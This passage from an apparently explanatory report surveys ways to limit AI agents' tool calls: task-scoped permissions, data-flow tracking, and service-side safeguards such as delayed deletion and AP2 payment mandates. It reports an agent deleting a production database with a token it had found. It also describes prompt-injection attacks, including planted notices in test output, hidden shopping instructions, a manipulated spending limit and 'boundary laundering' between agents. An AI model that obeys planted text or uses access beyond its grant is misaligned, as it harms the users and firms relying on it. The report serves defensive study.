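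This reply is convincing for refunds, where a shop can tolerate a small loss. It is much weaker for actions where a single permitted call can do severe damage. If an agent's job includes deleting old databases, a rule that lets it delete any database on a list will also let it delete a listed one that is still in use.

### What standards bodies and cloud providers offer

Official bodies have begun to address agents, but so far they have focused more on identity and delegation than on decisions about single calls. According to *Before the Tool Call*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, covering industry standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre has also issued a concept paper, which is not binding. Surapani and colleagues report that it lists authentication,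 governance and the ability to prove who did what as gaps. According to the concept paper, companies didn't design their audit systems for several agents passing work to one another.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has several relevant documents. Surapani and colleagues checked their status in August 2026:

| Document | Status in August 2026 | What it covers |
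|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Draft by individuals, which no working group had adopted | Agents' identity, delegated authority and audit |
| WIMSE | Working-group drafts | Identity of running software across systems |
| OAuth 2.1 | Working-group draft | Tidier and stricter rules for delegated access |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Published standard | Structured descriptions of the access an application wants |

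The first draft is the broadest, but it only implies a check before each action. Rich Authorization Requests could carry details such as an amount and a recipient if the shop and the payment service agree on what the fields mean and someone translates the employee's request into them. Surapani and colleagues found no standard that requires every agent's calls to pass through an independent check. *Before the Tool Call* proposes this requirement, with calls refused by default, but it comes from a single vendor.

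The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Its requirements for high-risk systems include automatic logging and a way for people to intervene and interrupt the system, but it leaves the design to the provider. Many agents, perhaps including the shop's, won't count as high-risk.

Cloud providers' controls are more concrete. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents, an agent runs under a role, and the platform checks every call against that role's permissions. Google ties credentials to individual tools, and Microsoft gives the agent's software an identity with its own role. Surapani and colleagues credit Amazon's design with substantial runtime enforcement because of these checks. But the checks consider the agent's role and the function being called, not the person who made the request or the task they described. When one Bedrock agent calls another, it uses its role's permissions, which nobody has narrowed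 to suit the task.

Some providers also support more specific checks. Google's toolkit for building agents can run a developer's code before each tool call, and Microsoft introduced a service in January 2026 that evaluates the intent and destination of an agent's actions as they happen. Developers using Google's option can have a small model review the calls, but this brings back the uncertainty that fixed rules avoid. A shop that wants a firm refund limit on any of these platforms still has to write the rule itself, for instance in the function that sends the refund to the payment service.

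## Tying permission to the task and its history

Fixed rules allow the 90-dollar refund because none of their limits is based on the employee's request for 40 dollars. Software can add such a limit with a task-scoped permission, which it creates when the task starts and cancels when the task ends.

Suppose the employee writes, "Refund 40 dollars to the customer on order 1123."

| | The shop's fixed rule | Permission for this task |
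|---|---|---|
| Tool | `issue_refund` | `issue_refund` |
| Object | Any order | Order 1123 |
| Recipient | Any customer on the list | The account that paid for order 1123 |
| Amount | Up to 100 dollars | 40 dollars |
| Duration | Until somebody changes the rule | One refund within ten minutes |

When the agent proposes a refund of 90 dollars, the check rejects it because the permission is for 40. It also rejects a second 40-dollar refund, because the first one used up the permission.

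The last column is the hardest to fill in. The employee's sentence includes the amount and the order number but no account, so the software has to work out that "the customer" means whoever paid for the order.

### Deriving the permission from the request

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose PAuth, a system in which the servers that receive an agent's calls work out what the user's task permits. They distinguish an operator, such as `transfer`, from an operation, which includes the values, such as a transfer of 100 dollars to Bob. OAuth scopes normally cover only operators, and finer scopes wouldn't be enough because some values aren't known yet when the user gives consent. If a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, nobody knows the amount until Citi returns the balance.

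The user first signs the text of the request, so the agent can't alter it, and every participating server receives a copy. A language model on each server translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The server never runs this program. Ordinary code extracts from it only the steps that determine the calls this server should receive, and the extract, called a slice, becomes the server's rule for the task. For the refund, the payment service's slice might look like this:

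```
let order = shop.get_order(1123)
assert order is not None
payments.issue_refund(order.paying_account, 40)
```

The payment service now needs proof that the account in the agent's call came from the order record. PAuth provides this in an envelope, which holds a value, a description of how a server produced it, and that server's signature. The agent carries envelopes between servers but can't forge them. In the bank example, Citi signs a balance of $1,200, and Chase divides it by four and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

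Sharma, Jiang and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 unwanted calls that changed a value, used a different tool or skipped a condition. Their benchmark is called AuthBench but is unrelated to the AuthBench by Yan and colleagues. When the requests were complete and clear, PAuth let all 100 tasks run without interrupting the user and stopped all 634 unwanted calls.

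A rule that compares exact values will stop a changed amount if the rule is correct, so the test mainly measures how well the model translated the requests. GPT-4.1 translated every request correctly, and two of the researchers checked the slices by hand. But they had rewritten the vaguer requests to make them precise. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without interruption and the other 29 required a question to the user.

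"Stopped" also only means that PAuth asked the user, so the outcome depends on their answer. "Transfer 301 dollars to Citi?" is much easier to judge than a shell command, but the evaluation didn't include people answering such questions.

A correct translation can still allow actions the user didn't intend. In one test task, the user asks the agent to refund the 10 dollars that just arrived from a friend. The slice identifies the friend only as the sender of an incoming payment of that amount. If someone else had also sent 10 dollars, the refund could go to the wrong person and still match the rule.

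PAuth also requires servers to receive the full text of the request, so the payment service would receive whatever the employee wrote about the customer. Translation cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task, depending on the model, and every server has to translate the request itself.

### Permissions that can only shrink

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) adapts Hardy's idea of an unforgeable reference to control tool calls. When the model proposes a call, a policy engine checks it and issues a signed token for a particular agent, session, action, resource and purpose. The token expires and can be used only a limited number of times. A separate gateway verifies it before passing the call to the tool. In the paper's banking policy, a token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds.

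AgentCap checks the amount and the recipient before it issues the token, which contains neither. It does this by looking at where each value came from. Whoever writes the policy marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's request, and others as untrusted, such as the text of an email. The policy also lists the arguments that need support from a trusted source. If an account number appears only in a planted note on a transaction, AgentCap won't issue a token for a payment to it.

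The banking policy protects only the recipient in this way. A shop that also protected the amount would catch the 90-dollar refund if 90 appeared nowhere in trusted material. If the employee had written "they want 90, but refund 40", both numbers would have a trusted source, and matching values wouldn't show which one the employee had approved. PAuth's translation would probably identify 40 as the approved amount.

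On AgentDojo, AgentCap cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.6% to 5.1% on GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero on GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, the share fell from 23.2% to 8.6% on GPT-4o and from 12.0% to zero on GPT-5.4. AgentCap also lowered the agents' task completion rate by 3 to 12 percentage points when there was no attack. Each figure comes from a single run.

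Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only tried to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. Others succeeded through an argument that the policy left unprotected or a field that nobody had labelled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies from the benchmark's tools and task descriptions and froze them before the test. A company can't see its employees' requests in advance, so its policies would probably fit less well.

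CapScope, a system for coding agents presented in *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026), stores permissions in the harness and never gives the agent a token. Before the agent opens any file, a model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. The harness turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. When the main agent hands part of the work to a sub-agent, the harness gives the sub-agent a smaller set of permissions within that limit.

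In the paper's example, a developer asks for a fix to failing login tests. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has altered a test file so that its output includes an official-looking notice to replace a signing key with the attacker's own. The sub-agent that reads the notice can run tests but can't edit code, so the harness blocks the change. A rule against suspicious file names wouldn't help, because the key is in an ordinary source file.

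The researchers compared CapScope with three alternatives, each in 75 runs with planted instructions:

| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Bug repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| Policy written for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

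Tying permissions to the task helped only moderately when every sub-agent had all of the task's permissions. Most of the improvement came when each sub-agent had only the permissions its own step needed, because the one that read the planted text usually couldn't act on it.

CapScope took more than twice as long as running without restrictions, partly because the model kept retrying calls that the harness had refused. In two of its seven failed repairs, the initial prediction had left out permission to edit the faulty code.

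All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a project file that the harness loads automatically as instructions. Bouras and colleagues explain that a sub-agent may receive more access than its step needs, or planted text may influence what the main agent requests for it.

The test covered five small Python bugs and one model, so it provides little evidence about larger projects. A permitted test command also runs the project's own code, whose effects the harness can't check, so CapScope still needs a sandbox.

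### Following data to the tool

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks each piece of data from its source to the tool that uses it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a version of the "Dual LLM" pattern, which splits an agent's work between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a Python program of the steps to take, but it never reads the emails, tickets or web pages that the agent encounters. The quarantined model extracts information from that material and has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

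For the refund, the program would contain the number 40. A demand for 400 dollars in the ticket might distort the quarantined model's summary of the complaint, but it couldn't change the 40 or add a step to the program. At most, it could affect which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes.

Sometimes the value has to come from the untrusted material, as when the employee asks for a refund of whatever amount the ticket mentions. The interpreter then stores the quarantined model's answer with a tag recording its origin. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up to CaMeL, describes the policies as Python functions that the interpreter runs when the program calls a tool. The shop's policy could refuse any refund whose amount came from a ticket.

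CaMeL guards against manipulation better than against the model's own mistakes. If the privileged model misreads 40 as 90 while writing the program, the interpreter treats 90 as trusted, and only a separate limit could block the payment. PAuth has an advantage here because the payment service translates the request independently.

Tags can also miss information that leaks through a program's choices. Suppose a program checks whether a private note mentions a takeover, then emails "yes" or "no" to an outside address. Both words come from the program, so neither carries a private tag, but the recipient still learns whether the note mentions a takeover. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally describes this weakness and notes that CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent such leaks by also tagging values that depend on these choices. The analysis doesn't cover whether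 the strict mode succeeds.

*CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way of stating rules about the order of events. A program can then be checked before it runs, for instance to confirm that an approval always comes before a payment.

### Harmful combinations of permitted calls

A check that evaluates each call separately misses leaks that take two permitted steps, such as reading a private file and then connecting to the internet. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa mention a reported case in which a malicious instruction in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

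For *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) built a system that considers an agent's earlier calls when deciding whether to allow a new one. It first collects facts about each tool, such as whether the tool reads sensitive data or uses the network, from the tool's description, source code and behaviour in a controlled environment. Logical rules then combine these facts with what the task permits and what the agent has already done. For example, a rule blocks a network call if the agent has already read private local data and the task doesn't authorise network calls after such a read. The same call would be allowed in a task that only looks up the weather.

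ToolGuardian classified all 20 test scenarios correctly, including eight with several steps. It did substantially worse when the researchers removed the rules about combinations. But they had designed the scenarios together with the rules, and accept that the perfect score shows only that the software implements the rules as intended.

Rules based on the order of calls are also imprecise. A support agent has to read a customer's record before writing to the customer, and a ban on sending anything after a private read would prevent this. Either the rule needs an exception for that recipient, or the system has to determine whether the message contains the private data. CaMeL can often do this because its interpreter tracks each value. In an ordinary agent, one model reads everything and writes the message, so nobody can reliably trace a sentence to its source.

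A simpler approach limits what one session can combine. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa adopt the Agents Rule of Two, which allows a session at most two of three properties: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate outside. A property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the access that introduced it, because the model may still have the data in its context. Sub-agents inherit the session's properties, so an agent can't escape the rule by delegating the last step.

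They would also make further access more expensive as a session approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of the combination that the session already has, the price is multiplied by

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

With one of the three properties, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system always refuses the third. Nobody has tested this proposal, and the refund agent shows how restrictive it could be. The agent routinely reads tickets from strangers, looks up customer records and sends money, so it has all three properties. The shop would have to split the work between separate sessions and control what passes between them.

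### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

In August 2026, the network and security company Cloudflare published a design that combines limits for each task with a record of the agent's actions. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* proposes judging every action by which agent is acting, which task it is doing, and which sensitive resources have already been accessed during the task, so permission for one action doesn't carry over to the next.

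An organisation first writes a template listing the permissions for each kind of task. When a task starts, the system grants only the permissions that are in the template and within the authority of the person and agent service involved. No later step can add permissions beyond these. A component called the Trust Ratchet can remove permissions during the task but can't restore them.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. At the start, the agent may also contact the processor's support desk. After the agent fetches the report, the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has confirmed that the support route is closed. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to comply, but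 the harness blocks the request. If the agent tries to open a direct connection instead, the network blocks it.

The design also restricts the summary to a status and some totals, with no free text, and sends it to a fixed channel. This works well for a nightly job whose steps hardly change. A support agent needs to write ordinary sentences to many people, so its template would have to be much less restrictive.

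Silverlock gives no test results and acknowledges that a broad ratchet policy will also block harmless actions. Several parts of the design, including the ratchet, aren't in any existing standard. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in routing agents' traffic through a network enforcement point, though such a point does block ways of bypassing the harness.

### Passing work to another agent

When one agent delegates work to another, it should grant only the authority that work requires. Surapani and colleagues describe authority as passing from a person through the operator and the main agent to sub-agents and finally to tools, shrinking along the way. They also want the person to be able to trace an action back to the original delegation and contest the action afterwards.

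Suppose the shop's support agent asks a payments agent to issue the refund. The payments agent needs permission for one 40-dollar refund on order 1123, and no access to other customers' orders. AgentCap enforces part of this with a rule for every token that one agent passes to another. If the parent token allows action *a* on resource *r* for *b* uses until time *e*, and permits *d* further handovers, the child token must satisfy

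a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

The gateway checks every signature in the chain back to the policy engine and confirms that nobody has revoked any of the tokens. In two small test scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to expand a token's permissions or use it in an unrelated session. But the resource has to stay the same when an agent passes on access, so an agent with access to a folder can't pass on access to just one file. CapScope can do this, for example by narrowing permission for `src/` to `src/parser.py`.

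Each handover also has to preserve the record of who asked. Silverlock cites a published OAuth standard, Token Exchange, which lets a token name the current agent and, nested inside that entry, the agents before it. The payment service could then record that the payments agent was acting for the support agent, which was acting for this employee.

A correct record of the employee's name doesn't guarantee that the instruction came from her. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the data from a database that contained a planted instruction, and the main agent correctly treated the result as untrusted. But it then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details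 to the attacker.

The researchers call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that any such group of agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data, even when each agent is secure by itself. The proof relies on a mild assumption about what users can ask for.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data to the next agent separately, so the model that plans that agent's work reads only the instructions. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL by itself, and in none with multi-CaMeL. The difference between the last two results is tiny on this benchmark, so the constructed attack is better evidence that the separate channel is needed. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was smaller with the strongest models.

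A shared agent raises a harder problem because it works for several people. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to read revenue data but Bob is not. If the agent summarises a discussion for Alice and then answers a question from Bob, it could reveal the revenue data to him. Restricting the agent to data both can read would be safe but would make it much less useful. Silverlock writes that nobody can yet build a complete solution, and suggests keeping each person's work separate in the meantime.

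### Who should write the policy

Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model-written policy also covers rules that a model drafted before the agent was deployed. He calls model-written policy circular, because text that misleads the agent could also widen its permissions. PAuth and CapScope both violate this ban by having a model work out what the task allows. The argument for using a model is that fixed code can't interpret an open-ended sentence.

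The circularity argument depends on what the model reads before it writes the permission. CapScope's model writes the permission before the agent opens any file, and nothing in the files can change it. All the attacks that succeeded against CapScope stayed within the limit set at the start. When the permission is written therefore matters more than whether a person or a model writes it.

However, it is hard to keep untrusted text out of the model's input. An employee may paste a customer's email into the request. CapScope's model reads file names, which an outside contributor can choose, and the evaluation didn't test attacks through them. PAuth's translator receives descriptions of the tools on every connected server, and a hostile server could put an instruction in one of them, although Sharma, Jiang and colleagues say that planted instructions can't reach the translator because it has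 no access to outside data. Mellafe Zuvic's objection still applies to these routes.

In one comparison, policies written by people did better than rules written by a model, but the people could see the task descriptions when they wrote them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent on AgentDojo with rules that GPT-4o wrote during each task. Without attacks, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks, compared with 78.4% under AgentCap's hand-written policies, and AgentCap also let fewer attacks succeed. Progent's rules often blocked legitimate values that GPT-4o had not predicted. The comparison doesn't show that the people who wrote AgentCap's policies could have done as well with requests they had never read.

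The two positions are easier to reconcile if a call has to satisfy both kinds of rule. The shop caps refunds at 100 dollars without using a model. For each task, a model may set a lower limit, such as 40 dollars, but it can't raise the cap. If somebody tricks the model into writing 5,000, the agent still can't refund more than 100. The model's mistakes can block a legitimate refund or fail to tighten the limit, but they can't allow a refund that the fixed rule forbids.

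This answers the circularity argument for refunds, where the shop can accept its ceiling. The answer is weaker for the agent that deletes old databases, where only the model's interpretation would separate the right database from the others on the list. An operator would be unwise to rely on that interpretation without asking a person to confirm the database's name.

Some requests don't need a model to interpret them. The shop's software could give the employee a form with fields for the order and the amount, and send those values directly to the check. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier design in which dragging a file onto an upload button authorises only that upload. Employees lose the convenience of typing a sentence, but a form may be the better choice for a task they do fifty times a day.

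### Vague requests

When the employee types only "sort out this customer's refund", a model can still write a useful rule if the missing amount is in a source the shop trusts. The rule could require the refund to equal whatever amount the order system shows as due. PAuth handles such cases with signed envelopes, which improves on fixed limits but depends on the order record being correct.

The approach fails when the amount depends on judgement or on something the customer wrote. If a model would have to work out a value from a text, PAuth represents it as an unknown that no number can match, so the payment service asks the user. An agent can avoid this interruption by reading the text first and submitting a more precise request that highlights the new value, but the user must then approve that request. That approval is the only safeguard left if the value came from an attacker's ticket.

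A fixed rule can't supply the missing amount, and a model that takes it from the ticket may be using a number an attacker wrote. The employee has to provide or confirm the amount, so a check that stops to ask for it is working properly.

### Plans that change midway

An agent may also discover during a task that it needs something the request didn't mention. For example, it may look up order 1123 and find that the shop charged the customer twice and owes 80 dollars. A permission to refund only 40 dollars would block the correct refund. When money is involved, going back to the employee is a small inconvenience, because she may not know about the second charge and would want to.

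Constant questions would be much more tiresome with a coding agent that finds the bug in an unexpected file. CapScope can ask the user to approve one extra permission without changing the others, but Bouras and colleagues switched this off for their tests, so they have no data on how often it would ask. CaMeL's program can include alternative steps, but only those the privileged model wrote into it at the start. Cloudflare's design is the strictest, because not even a person can widen a running task's access, and work that needs more has to start again as a new task.

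Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest a middle course. The owner sets an outer limit in advance, and within it the agent can temporarily gain extra permissions by drawing on a budget that refills gradually. Repeated requests use more of the budget, and the model can compare how much different permissions would use before it chooses a plan. A coding agent could then open one more file without asking anybody, while an agent that kept requesting more access would run out of budget and have to wait for its owner. It is unclear whether models would plan sensibly around such a budget, and the owner still has to set the outer limit before knowing what access the work will require.

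## Limits set by the service that receives the action

Rules inside the deployer's system can stop only the calls that pass through them. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion straight to Railway with a token it had found, so by then only Railway could have refused it. Databases, mail providers, deployment platforms and payment networks can also refuse such requests, because they receive them even when the agent has avoided the harness's checks or used a credential nobody meant to give it.

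A service also has information that the harness may lack. The payment service in the refund example has no record of the 40 dollars the employee asked for, but it does have a record of which account paid for the order. If it sends refunds only to that account, the agent can't use a refund to send 400 dollars to a stranger, whatever its task was.

Services often can't tell an agent from other software. Abdelwahab writes that Railway handled the PocketOS deletion exactly as it would have handled one from a deployment script. Some retailers now treat agents separately. In October 2026 Walmart announced that each agent would get its own profile on the customer's account, according to a Polish news report, *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. Engadget's *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts* (2026) reports that Amazon, Delta and United Airlines have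 banned shopping agents, which also blocks purchases that customers want.

| Limit | Error it stops | Error it only makes recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Token for certain operations | Any other operation | None |
| Token for one environment | Changes anywhere else | None |
| Short token lifetime | Use of an old token found later | None |
| Delayed deletion | None | A deletion that somebody notices in time |
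| Separate backups | None | Loss of data that existed at the last copy |
| Draft before sending | A message that the user reads and rejects | None |
| Staged deployment | A change that a reviewer rejects | A fault in a release, if the old version still works |
| Spending cap | Spending above the cap | None |

### Narrow and short-lived tokens

Restricting a token by operation works well when the agent's job never requires the dangerous operation. In November 2026 Google let users connect Gemini, its AI assistant, to their bank accounts with read-only access. Engadget reports that Gemini can't use the connection to move money. The restriction prevents a mistaken transfer through that connection, but Gemini could still include a balance in a message to the wrong person.

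Railway's tokens mostly restrict where an agent can act. A token for the staging environment would have protected PocketOS's production volume, but it wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong volume within staging. Administrators can also set policies that switch off certain actions for other members of a workspace. When Abdelwahab wrote about this in April 2026, both available policies concerned public network access, so neither prevented deletions.

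Short token lifetimes protect against misuse of tokens that people leave in files. The token at PocketOS was long-lived, whereas those for Railway's Model Context Protocol server expire quickly. But a short lifetime does not stop an agent that misreads its task while its token is valid, because deleting a database can take only seconds.

### Railway's change to deletion

Railway's API used to delete volumes immediately, but it now allows 48 hours to undo a deletion, as the dashboard does. Abdelwahab announced the change within days of the PocketOS incident, and Railway's changelog entry of 1 May, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), gives that incident as the reason. Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

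The simplified code that Abdelwahab published delays deletion by default and calculates when to carry it out. Railway emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators. Customers can't work normally with the volume or browse its files until an administrator uses the link, according to an automated reply in the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*.

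The delay therefore doesn't prevent an outage. If an agent sent the same request today, the car-rental firms would presumably still lose access to their bookings, but an administrator could restore them with the link if somebody noticed within 48 hours. Customers complain at once when a live database disappears, but a company might not miss an archive until the end of the year.

Some customers have found the delay inconvenient. One reports in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* that a volume awaiting deletion still took up space, so Railway wouldn't let them deploy a replacement. Another, meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, saw deleted volumes still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept trying to delete them. An agent could make the same mistake and look for another way to remove the data. A service can reduce this risk by stating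 in its reply that it has scheduled the deletion.

Separate backups cover some cases that the delay doesn't, such as a deletion that nobody notices for a week or an agent that overwrites records without deleting the volume. They can't restore anything added since the last copy, and they help only if the agent's credential can't delete them too.

### Drafts and staged changes

Nobody can undo an email once the recipient has read it, so the protection has to come before sending. A mail provider can let an agent save drafts and require a separate permission to send them. The user then reviews the recipient and the text. In the earlier calendar example, this would keep the salary details inside the company if the user checked the address. The provider has to enforce the separation, because an agent whose token allows both steps can send the message without review.

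Staged deployment does something similar for software. Railway's dashboard collects changes to a project and shows the differences, but the changes don't take effect until somebody deploys them. A reviewer who sees that a change would remove a database can discard the change. A platform can also release a new version to a few users first, so that a faulty release affects fewer people while the team restores the old version. Restoring the old code won't bring back records that the new code has overwritten.

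These controls have to cover every route to the live system. Railway lets administrators hide an environment's settings and logs from other members, but those members can still trigger a deployment there by pushing code. An agent with a member's access could presumably do the same.

### Spending caps

If a company that checks each charge enforces a spending cap, the agent cannot exceed its budget. Walmart caps agents' spending at 50, 100 or 200 dollars, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), and has reserved the right to ask for approval even below the cap. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* advertises a hard spending cap and says Gemini "is designed to stay within your budget". If that phrase describes only the model's behaviour, a misled model could still overspend.

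For card payments, the issuing bank can enforce the limit. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains that an issuer can create a payment token for a particular merchant, amount and period, and check all three before money moves. The definition of the cap also matters. The paper notes that some digital-currency permissions to spend ten units allow two payments of five, even if the user approved only one payment of ten.

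A cap doesn't stop a wrong purchase below the limit. The customer then has to return the goods or dispute the charge, and TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini* reports that Google Wallet doesn't handle refunds for Gemini's purchases. However, Google Pay's help page says that an agent's purchase fails if the price changes significantly after the user confirms it.

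### How a signed mandate ties payment to a purchase

A cap limits how much an agent spends but not what it buys. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a mandate, a signed record of what the user authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies two linked mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may make a particular purchase, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for it.

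Suppose a user asks an agent to buy ten printer cartridges. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the items and a price of 180 dollars. Software computes a hash of this checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes, and puts it in both mandates:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(signed checkout)

The user reviews the purchase on a trusted surface, a screen that must run on ordinary code and not a language model. After approving, the user signs the mandates with their own credential, or a company the other parties trust signs them on the user's behalf. If the agent then tries to buy a thousand cartridges, the merchant has to issue a new checkout with a different hash, and the signed mandates won't match it.

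| Who verifies | What they check |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The Checkout Mandate is valid and matches the checkout the merchant signed |
| Credential provider, which supplies the means of payment | The Payment Mandate is valid, before releasing a payment credential |
| Card network, if it takes part | The Payment Mandate is valid |
| Merchant's payment processor | The payment credential is for this checkout |

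Ordinary code must perform all of these checks, even if a company uses a language model to handle the conversation. AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the companies don't have to trust its account of what the user wanted. The companies also return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute. The specification doesn't cover how long to keep the receipts or how to settle the dispute.

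According to the specification, a normal online checkout can often do the same job when the user is present. The user can approve the final basket on the merchant's own page.

### When the user is absent

A user who leaves before the agent has found an offer can't approve the final basket. They instead approve open mandates, which set limits on what the agent can buy. For the cartridges, these might allow ten of a certain type for at most 200 dollars, from either of two shops, by Friday.

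Each open mandate includes the agent's public key, so another agent can't use it without the matching private key. When the agent finds an offer, it signs closed mandates for that exact checkout and presents them with the open ones. The merchant compares the basket with the user's limits on the purchase, and the credential provider compares the payment with the limits on payment. The agent must reveal only the limits that each party needs, so the merchant doesn't necessarily learn that the user would have paid 200 dollars.

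These limits would stop an order for a thousand cartridges or a payment to a third shop. But if the agent chose an overpriced set for 199 dollars, the order would pass every check.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. It also forbids the agent from presenting further open mandates unless it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that the agent can't approve several purchases with the same mandate. Because this rule depends on the agent's own software following it, the companies that verify mandates also need to record which ones they have already accepted.

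### What security tests found

A hidden instruction can mislead the agent before anyone signs anything. Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built an AP2 shopping agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six that ranking clearly contradicted the request. Without the instruction, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first.

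The study covered only one model and one shopping request, and the user would still have had to approve the basket. But a user who has left can't catch the substitution, and the signatures would be valid either way.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed version 0.2 and listed 48 threats. They rated eight of these as high risk in at least one type of deployment. The ratings come from a scoring formula, so they don't show how often such attacks happen. The researchers found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own.

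In one demonstration, a user wants to spend no more than 50 dollars on a camera. The merchant's terms lead the agent to request an 80-dollar limit with no restriction on who receives the money, supposedly to allow for changes at checkout. The user accepts this explanation, and the merchant charges 80 dollars. The attack relies on a poorly revised instruction that made the agent's consent check too lenient. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum, state when the recipient is unrestricted, and reject a maximum above the user's limit.

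*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) describes other problems that arise after signing, when somebody submits a valid mandate twice or uses it in the wrong context. Even without an attacker, a badly configured agent may resubmit a mandate while retrying a payment. Version 0.2 added defences against such reuse.

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) nevertheless found 14 flaws in the sample code for version 0.2.0. It attributes three of them to gaps in the specification, including unenforced limits on who may receive a payment. That attribution is hard to reconcile with the specification, which requires verifiers to check every limit in an open mandate. The researchers confirmed one flaw against a running server and demonstrated the others in the code. Companies that write their own software may not have the same bugs.

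The payment method also affects which parts of a mandate are enforced. AP2 has an extension for stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar. The program that moves a stablecoin checks only the details the user's wallet signed. In 31,800 trials on copies of deployed code, You et al. found that a common payment method fixes the recipient, amount and expiry but doesn't identify the order. It also lets anyone who holds the signature submit the payment.

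In one sample of 26,653 payment authorisations on Base, a network run by Coinbase, 98.7% used a route open to anyone holding the authorisation. The risk is limited because the holder can't redirect the money or increase the amount with this method. Including a fingerprint of the mandate's terms in the signed data ties the payment to the order without changing the stablecoin.

### Where AP2 stands

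The published specification of the Agent Payments Protocol is version 0.2, released in April 2026. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that this is a pre-release number. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys, now oversees the protocol, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

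Google reports that by November 2026 Gemini was using AP2 for purchases, with digital tokens on supported Mastercard and Visa cards. AP2 therefore has at least one large public user, which it lacked when Aviv and colleagues did their tests. According to PYMNTS's *Google Brings Its Wallet to the iPhone* (2026), shoppers can set a limit and confirm before Gemini buys.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely share information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a framework for sharing it. Until these companies adopt such a framework, a bank may know the merchant and the amount but not whether the user wanted ten cartridges or a thousand.

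Consumers may also be slow to use the absent mode. Digiday reports that in a survey by Okta, which sells login software, 31% said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase they hadn't reviewed, and 41% said they wouldn't do so at all.

### Acts that a service cannot judge or undo

A service rarely has information about the user's purpose. Railway can't tell whether a developer has finished with an old test database, and a mail provider can't tell whether a customer list belongs in a message to an accountant. AP2 gives a service more information about the user's wishes than most services get, but only what the user or the agent put into the mandate.

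The service also can't reverse some acts. If an agent publishes a secret key, the service can cancel the key to prevent further use, but it can't recover data that somebody has already copied with it. If the agent sends a patient's medical record to a stranger, the service has no similar way to prevent further use. For these acts, an operator has to withhold the permission or arrange a review before the agent publishes or sends anything.

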